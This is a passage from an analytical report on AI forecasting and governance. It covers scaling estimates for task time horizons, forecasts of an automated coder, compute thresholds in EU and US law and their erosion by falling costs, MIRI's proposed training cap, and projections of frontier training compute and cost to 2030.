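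The line flattened somewhat at the top. Meta had trained its models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. After a correction for this, the single slope explained 95% of the variation. This is modest support for the theory, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They had only two model families, inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama on METR's own tasks less carefully than METR usually does.

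Their estimate of γ is about 0.45, which can be turned around to give a training requirement:

increase in effective compute = (increase in horizon)^(1 ÷ 0.454)

Doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. Going from 27 hours to a month is a 6.2-fold increase and takes about 55 times as much. If the model with the 27-hour horizon used about as much compute as Astra, a one-month horizon would need

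55 × 1.6 × 10^27 ≈ 9 × 10^28 FLOP

with the methods of late 2026. That is a gap of 1.7 powers of ten from Astra, or 1.0 from what the largest data centre could do in 90 days.

This slope can't account for recent progress unless methods have improved much faster than before. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, which on this slope would require 160 times as much effective compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 32. Whitfill and colleagues had estimated from the older trend that methods improve efficiency 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. Either efficiency is now improving at a rate near the top of that interval, or a slope estimated from Llama and Qwen doesn't apply to models trained with far more reinforcement learning. If the slope has changed, the estimate of 9 × 10^28 is too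 high.

The paper mainly forecasts the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth continues at its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

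The flattening in the data may be a sign of diminishing returns to compute. Including diminishing returns in the model made the delays longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers made little difference, since halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

The baseline in these forecasts is already out of date. On METR's current trend, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so it would hardly be delayed. The conclusion still matters for harder milestones if computation is the only limit on research, as the model assumes. That assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI researchers improve AI without more chips, so anyone who expects such a process will think the projected delays are far too long.

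### Three routes to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has built a model that allows AI to speed up its own development. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a version with the same form as Cotra's model, but the group considers benchmark trends better evidence for the requirement than comparisons with the brain.

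One way to estimate the requirement is to guess what time horizon an automated coder would have, extend METR's trend as a function of effective compute, and read off the compute at that horizon. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had decided that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and the assumption a forecaster makes about this can change the forecast enormously. The project's August update therefore added two other ways to set the requirement.

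The group's preferred one is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the date changes with other values the update mentions.

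| Present uplift | Doubling time (months) | Required uplift | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | April 2030 |

The method's main attraction is that its result hardly depends on the required uplift. The result does depend a good deal on present uplift, and the evidence on that is poor. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average estimate of uplift was 4 times. Seven months earlier the estimate was 1.25 times, but that was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, so the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing.

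In the full model, these estimates determine the shape of a curve that relates effective compute to the share of coding tasks AI can do. The requirement is the point on that curve where AI can do all of them. A reader quoted in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's update raised the more basic objection that an AI which makes programmers much faster may still be useless without them. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair sign of how much work remains for people.

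The third method uses the leading company's revenue. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the index has been rising about 15 points a year. A forecaster who thought an automated coder would bring in ten times today's revenue would place it 15 points above today's level, then convert those points into effective compute. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, how many chips a company sets aside for customers, and how quickly businesses adopt the product.

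All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs before working out the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and the group concedes that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

The August update also casts doubt on the quantity that all three methods estimate. Effective compute depends on a measure of capability, because we can't calculate how much compute a better method saved without deciding when two models are equally good. The group's website now displays Epoch AI's index by default, partly because treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". A developer can now put the same number of operations into pretraining, reinforcement learning or material written by a larger model,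 with quite different results. The forecasting model still assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the index. The compute figure it produces is less reliable than the date.

### How the forecasts moved

Changes to the model have sometimes moved the dates more than new evidence has. The group's first model, from April 2025, predicted a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 version put it in 2032, mostly because the group modeled research automation differently. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

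In the August 2026 figures copied from the forecast site, Kokotajlo's median under the uplift method alone is October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. This is earlier than the simple formula's May 2028 because AI speeds up its own development in the full model. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, found the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can.

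Less than three months later, the group revised its dates again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates that into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

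Lifland and colleagues now expect a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Among the group's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

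A revision this large relies heavily on one estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which is much closer to what the August model predicted. Outsiders can't easily judge which end of the range is more accurate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

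## Compute thresholds in law and how falling costs weaken them

Since 2023, several governments have adopted rules that place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a *compute threshold*. To set these thresholds, governments have had to judge how much computation deserves concern before forecasters agree. The thresholds chosen so far range from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. They are fixed, but the compute needed for any given capability falls every year.

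### What the rules say

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. As of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that amount matches the most advanced models and therefore poses *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm.

A developer must report such a model within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold, according to guidance from the European Commission. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. It may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but these duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

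The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The guidance uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission says this is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that dataset would be

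10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or 17 trillion, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained on biological data. Biological models are much smaller than language models, so the general threshold would have covered none of them. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in 2024, used about 10^24 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

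California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The difference between this total and pretraining compute alone grows as developers put more compute into post-training. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The firm adds that the law's definitions are due for an update every year.

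New York's RAISE Act originally used a test that combined 10^26 operations with a minimum cost in dollars. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts this test with California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The last column below applies the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per H100-hour, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

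| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Cost of a run that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, biological data | 10^23 | Revoked January 2025 | $96,000 |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10^24 | Proposal | $960,000 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Enforceable since August 2026 | $9.6 million |
| US order, general | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | $96 million |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed September 2025 | $96 million |
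| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025 | $96 million |

### Where the numbers came from

Lawmakers' published reasons for the thresholds concern the leading models and their cost, not the compute that a particular danger requires. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to single out the most advanced models. When negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, the obvious example was GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was five times GPT-4's total, so it was aimed at the next generation of models.

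SB 53's author defended the threshold of 10^26 operations in similar terms. In an analysis published by the California Legislature, he described companies that spend "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training their most advanced models. A training run of that size now costs about $96 million at rental prices, so a company can reach the threshold while spending less than he described.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to deal with this by using two tests. According to the California State Assembly's summary, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. At October 2026 rents, $100 million buys 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, so the two tests would set almost the same threshold. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the same money would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2030,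 and the cost test would exempt some models above 10^26 FLOP.

A threshold in dollars therefore rises automatically as hardware gets cheaper. That spares small companies, but it also exempts more powerful models each year.

### How many models exceed them

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, China's Huawei and France's Mistral. Only two models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

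Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold. When it tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is more accurate than the factor of ten assumed earlier for newer models, but still too imprecise to classify a model near the threshold, such as Inflection-2, which used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP according to its developer. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers report.

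Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected future counts by estimating the size of each year's largest training run, assuming that other models would be spread out below it roughly as in the past, and multiplying the resulting shares by the expected number of notable models. The scenarios below differ in investment, the number of models released and how many come close to the largest.

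| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

These figures leave out models that were not notable enough for Epoch AI's database, and they count all versions built on one training run as a single model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

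One remedy is for the law to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, as in the last column of the table. On the median projection, regulators would then have about 11 new models to examine in 2030, instead of a list that had grown to 235. But the threshold would move whenever a company completed a larger run, so developers could not be sure years ahead which rules would apply to them.

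The EU has been debating its own threshold since at least 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to lighten the burden on local firms. Mistral had the most obvious interest in a change, because Epoch AI estimated that its two largest models used 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold of 10^25. Some experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a revision by April 2026, and the threshold in the July text is still 10^25.

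Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. But those trends can justify moving it in either direction. Suppose the threshold was right at the end of 2023. Three years later, with training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold:

to cover only the leading models: 10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

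to cover the same capability as before: 10^25 ÷ 2.7^3 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500. The higher one would cover GPT-6 Astra and very little else, while the lower one would cover models that cost half a million dollars to train. The Commission's stated aim of identifying the most advanced models supports the higher threshold. Someone who worries about what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do in 2023, and thinks society is no better protected against it now, should prefer the lower one.

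### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute generally produces a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model yet to test. Compute is also fairly easy to measure and for outsiders to verify, and a high threshold exempts the many developers who can't afford large runs.

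Heim and Koessler claim only that compute works as a first filter. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine, but they should decide what safeguards a model needs by testing the model itself. The European rules partly follow this pattern, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed number. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that Meta's far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. From their published parameters and tokens:

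Falcon 180B: 6 × 1.8 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model used about a fifth of the compute, so a threshold between the two figures would have covered the weaker model and exempted the stronger one. Hooker also pointed out that better tools or more time to reason can improve a model a good deal after training without adding to its training compute. She preferred to combine thresholds that adjust as the field changes with other measures of risk.

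Later events have mostly supported Hooker's objection to a fixed number. Reasoning models arrived within months of her paper, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller training run. But both GPT models were almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold would have covered them anyway. A threshold set well below the frontier can still cover leading developers whose efficiency differs widely, but it becomes less reliable as models trained with less compute catch up.

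The alternatives also have problems. A capability test comes after the developer has paid for training, and a model's failing it doesn't prove that the model is harmless. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it has little to do with what the company's models can do, and a well-funded start-up may have none. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from a group of academics after his veto, concluded that training compute was the most attractive cost measure available but that legislators should generally combine it with other measures. SB 53 combines it with revenue, but this narrows the law further and still leaves out a dangerous model trained with little compute.

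California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### A billion-dollar capability for a few million

How soon that happens depends on how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. With *p* for the annual improvement in price-performance and *g* for the annual gain in efficiency:

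cost after t years = cost now ÷ (p × g)^t

Take a capability that costs $1 billion to train now, about what a run the size of Claude Mythos would cost at October 2026 rents. With hardware improving 1.49 times a year and methods 3 times:

$1 billion ÷ (1.49 × 3)^4 ≈ $2.5 million

If hardware gets no cheaper, better methods alone bring the cost down to about $12 million, as in the earlier example of a 10^27 FLOP run. That is about five times the cost if hardware prices also fall, but a medium-sized company could still afford it. The assumed rate of efficiency improvement affects the estimate more than the assumption about hardware prices does.

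| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after four years, hardware improving | Cost after four years, hardware prices flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | $13 million | $63 million |
| 3× | $2.5 million | $12 million |
| 10× | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The same formula shows how long a poorer actor has to wait:

delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(p × g)

For an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget, the delay is 4.6 years, or 6.3 if hardware prices stay flat.

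A real follower could take longer than this because the formula assumes that everyone has the best methods. Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient developer got 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. A small group with that disadvantage would need about $150 million after four years instead of $2.5 million, or would have to wait another 2.7 years. It would also have to pay for staff and at least some experiments.

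However, a follower is reproducing something that already exists, and can often train on the output of stronger models. MIRI's median rate for catching up with earlier models was a factor of 16 a year, which cuts the delay from 4.6 years to 2.2. GPT-6 Astra showed its cyber abilities in September 2026, so those delays would put a similar model within reach of an actor with a thousandth of OpenAI's budget between late 2028 and spring 2031. The range is rough, and a group with the 61-fold handicap could fall well outside it.

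Publishing a model's weights removes the delay. The 2023 US order (Federal Register, 2023) had the Commerce Department consult the public about such models, partly because users can remove the safeguards. The EU exempts developers of open models from some of its paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Why the largest developers still get there first

Falling costs help rich developers as well as poor ones. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance over time. The *performance effect* is that each actor gets better performance for the same money.

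In the worked example, a small company can buy the 2026 capability for $2.5 million in 2030. A leading developer that still spends $1 billion will then have 400 times as much effective compute as it had in 2026. Neither has gained on the other, because the ratio between their budgets hasn't changed. But leading developers have been increasing spending on their largest runs 3.5-fold each year, so anyone with a constant budget falls further behind even as they become more capable.

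Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. This is the best argument for a threshold near the frontier. A government that watches a few large developers should learn about a dangerous capability some years before it becomes widely available, and can use the time to prepare. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend that the leading developers test their models for new risks and share what they find, and that governments build defences or, for the most dangerous capabilities, try to slow their spread.

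But a lead in capability is only useful for defence in some fields. In cybersecurity, the owner of the strongest model can find and fix flaws before others find them with weaker models, as long as the people who run the affected software install the fixes. A lead helps less in biology, because even if a better model helps to design a vaccine, somebody still has to test, manufacture and administer it. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause an epidemic, it makes little difference that other models are far more skilled.

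The argument also depends on large developers noticing what their models can do. Cheap experiments with an existing model sometimes reveal abilities that its developer missed, so the first discovery of an ability may not happen at the frontier.

### A cap that would have to keep falling

The laws described so far allow developers to train models of any size if they meet certain duties. MIRI, which thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would forbid large runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. The cap is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and about 1/1,600 of the central estimate for Astra.

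The cap has a different purpose, which is to rule out a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much compute would be enough to cause one with better methods, so MIRI set the cap low to leave a wide margin. Even 10^24 FLOP offers no guarantee, since Cotra estimates that a human brain does about that much computation while growing up.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, August 2026) examines how training compute thresholds could fail. A threshold works only if dangerous models need clusters large enough for governments to monitor, and if models below the threshold stay harmless. More efficient training methods undermine both conditions. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, but this monitoring is more intrusive and eventually impractical. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks governing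 AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year for four years, the same result would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 11 days on those chips, and a limit that looked strict when the treaty began would be far too loose.

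For this reason, the proposed regime also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could regain control of chips that had spread too widely, though with difficulty. The research restrictions would be hard to enforce because a state would have to convince its rivals that it had no secret programme, and harder still if AI systems could do the research themselves.

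Barnett cites estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The higher figures partly reflect the use of large models to train small ones, and developers could not build new large models under a cap. They would also lose the gains that appear only at larger scale. A cap might therefore remain effective for longer than a simple extrapolation implies, though developers could still make improvements with existing data and methods.

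All of this assumes that the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. Barnett notes that states have no reliable way to prove to each other that every copy of a model is gone. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control the chips that could run it as well as those that could train another. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra sets a lower bar than Barnett's idea of catastrophe, but a limit on training alone would already be too late to prevent a model capable of advanced cyber attacks.

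## Projecting frontier training runs to 2030

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The longer developers can keep enlarging their runs, the further they will exceed fixed thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP. Several trends combine to produce this growth, and two of them have a limit. Projecting each trend separately to 2030, rather than extending the overall rate, shows when growth is likely to slow.

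### Splitting the trend into parts

The largest training run uses some share of all the AI chips that the industry has paid for. With utilisation held constant, the growth rates multiply:

growth of largest run = industry spending × price-performance × run's share of all AI chips × run length

The first two parts determine the supply of computation. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with the 49% annual gain in price-performance, this makes the supply grow about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth rate Epoch AI finds for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year, so for the total to grow fivefold, the run's share of all chips must also have grown about 1.4-fold a year.

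| Part | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry spending | 1.7× | 0.23 | What investors will pay |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.17 | None expected by 2030 |
| Run's share of all AI chips | 1.4× | 0.15 | 100% |
| Run length | 1.4× | 0.15 | About nine months |
| All four | 5× | 0.70 | |

The split is approximate because the rates come from slightly different periods, but the last two parts have supplied more than two-fifths of the growth, and neither can keep growing indefinitely. As long as all four grow at steady rates, their product is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the line alone doesn't show that two of them will stop growing.

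### From 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to 2030

Nesov's estimate for Claude Mythos gives a starting point in spring 2026. Four years later:

everything keeps growing: 1.3 × 10^27 × 5^4 ≈ 8 × 10^29 FLOP

runs stop lengthening: 1.3 × 10^27 × 3.6^4 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

the run's share also stops growing: 1.3 × 10^27 × 2.5^4 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP

The costs below assume that rent per operation falls from its October 2026 level as fast as price-performance improves. The last row assumes that developers spend no more on a training run in 2030 than they do now.

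| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Largest run, spring 2030 (FLOP) | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 5× | 8 × 10^29 | $190 billion |
| All but run length | 3.6× | 2 × 10^29 | $50 billion |
| Spending and price-performance | 2.5× | 5 × 10^28 | $12 billion |
| Price-performance only | 1.49× | 6 × 10^27 | $1.5 billion |

The top row exceeds one of its own limits, because if Mythos trained for three months, as Nesov assumed, 1.4-fold annual growth in training time would make a run last nearly a year by 2030. The starting point is also uncertain. If Anthropic used only 3 × 10^26 FLOP, every figure in the table would fall by a factor of four. However, the chip count for GPT-6 Astra suggests that at least one developer reached about 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

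### Counting gigawatts instead

Nesov's own projection starts from the electrical power that a leading developer is likely to have each year, rather than from a trend in training compute. It assigns part of that power to one run and converts that part into FLOP using the chips likely to be available. It assumes that every run lasts three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Year of model | Power for the run (gigawatts) | Developer's total at the previous year's end (gigawatts) | Training compute (FLOP) |
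|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 1 to 2 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 | 3 to 4 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 | 10 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 5 | 17 | 8 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 7 | 28 | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2031 | 11 | 40 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

Compute grows 3.9-fold a year until 2028, then 2.2-fold a year until 2031. From 2027 on, the run takes between a quarter and a third of the developer's power, so the later growth comes from more power and better chips. The fourfold jump in 2029 comes mostly from the switch to Nvidia's Rubin chips, which do about 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Blackwell. Part of that gain comes from specialising in 8-bit arithmetic, which Rubin does 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit. Earlier chips were only twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a developer who needed 16-bit training would gain much less from the switch.

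Epoch AI expects Meta's planned Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the site could perform 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly more than Nesov's figure for 2028.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicts that the largest training run will use about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a thousand times more than the largest at the time of writing. It extrapolates from growth in training compute of four to five times a year. Growth of only three times a year from Mythos would reach 10^29 FLOP by spring 2030.

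Nesov and Epoch AI therefore agree on 2030, though partly by luck, since Epoch AI combined a faster growth rate with a lower starting point. Still, 10^29 is a reasonable central estimate because it falls between the projection in which only run length stops growing and the one in which the run's share also stops growing.

### Who pays

A $190 billion run would far exceed any developer's present budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. It puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If Astra took 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, its final run would have cost about $1.5 billion at market rents, or 3% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget. OpenAI could therefore pay for a run several times larger without raising more money if it ran fewer experiments or served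 fewer customers.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute bills can't keep growing at their current pace until 2030. Anthropic's has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, the two companies would together spend about $3.9 trillion in 2029. Bogaart and colleagues report that cloud companies' capital spending should exceed $1 trillion in 2027. If it then grew 70% a year, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2029. The comparison is rough, because cloud companies pay for chips upfront while renters pay over several years, but customers' bills can't outgrow the investment behind them for long.

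Revenue has so far risen almost as fast as computing bills. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion in August. That is still less than its computing bill, so the company depends on investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market flotation on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The money would cover two years of computing at the autumn rate, but only about one if the bill keeps quadrupling.

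The cloud companies have less room to increase spending than their size suggests. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that they are expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds that cash, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

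Growth of 2.5 times a year requires the industry to invest close to 3% of the world's annual output in 2029, up from almost 1% in 2026, so it is not a cautious lower limit. Investors might agree to that if AI were visibly raising productivity across the economy. If they lost confidence, the largest run of 2030 could be much nearer the bottom row of the cost table.

### Chips, power and construction

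It takes time to turn money into computation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each kind of project takes. The last column shows when each would have to start for a training run to begin in January 2030.

| Project | Time needed (years) | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | 0.5 | Mid-2029 |
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 | 2028 |
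| Very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 | 2027 |
| Upgrade of an existing chip factory | 2 | Start of 2028 |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 | 2025 |

Nearly all the chips for a training run in early 2030 will have to come from factories that exist or are under construction by December 2026. Work on data centres can start later, since companies can build gigawatt sites in about two years.

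Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onward. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July 2026.

Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Investors prefer to pay for one step, see whether it earns money, and then decide on the next, so longer construction also delays every later decision. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

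Spending doesn't show such a slowdown yet. Epoch AI's projection started with OpenAI's spending growing 2.2 times a year, and OpenAI then tripled its budget for 2026. Determined companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

The size of the largest single data centre is a better indicator of strain. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 6 million by January 2028, compared with 3.7 million at Hyperion. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, growth in the size of the largest site will slow from 3.3-fold to about 2.2-fold a year.

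Developers can respond by training across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Reinforcement learning makes this easier, because separate data centres can generate a model's practice attempts with little communication between them.

**Electricity** puts the top projection in perspective. On Nesov's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. A three-month run of 8 × 10^29 FLOP would then need

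8.1 × 10^29 ÷ (0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 5.1 × 10^21) ≈ 51 gigawatts

All the world's AI computing today draws tens of gigawatts. Spreading the run over nine months would cut its power requirement to 17 gigawatts, still more than the 10 gigawatts that *AI in 2030* projects for the largest runs of 2030. Few power plants produce even 10 gigawatts, so developers would have to combine several sites or add their own gas turbines, solar panels and batteries.

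The lower projections look feasible. A three-month run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP needs about 3 gigawatts of Rubin chips. OpenAI forecasts internally that its total capacity will pass 10 gigawatts in 2027, so such a run would need less than a third of its fleet. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 13 gigawatts if it lasts three months, or a little over 4 if it lasts nine.

### A larger share of the same chips

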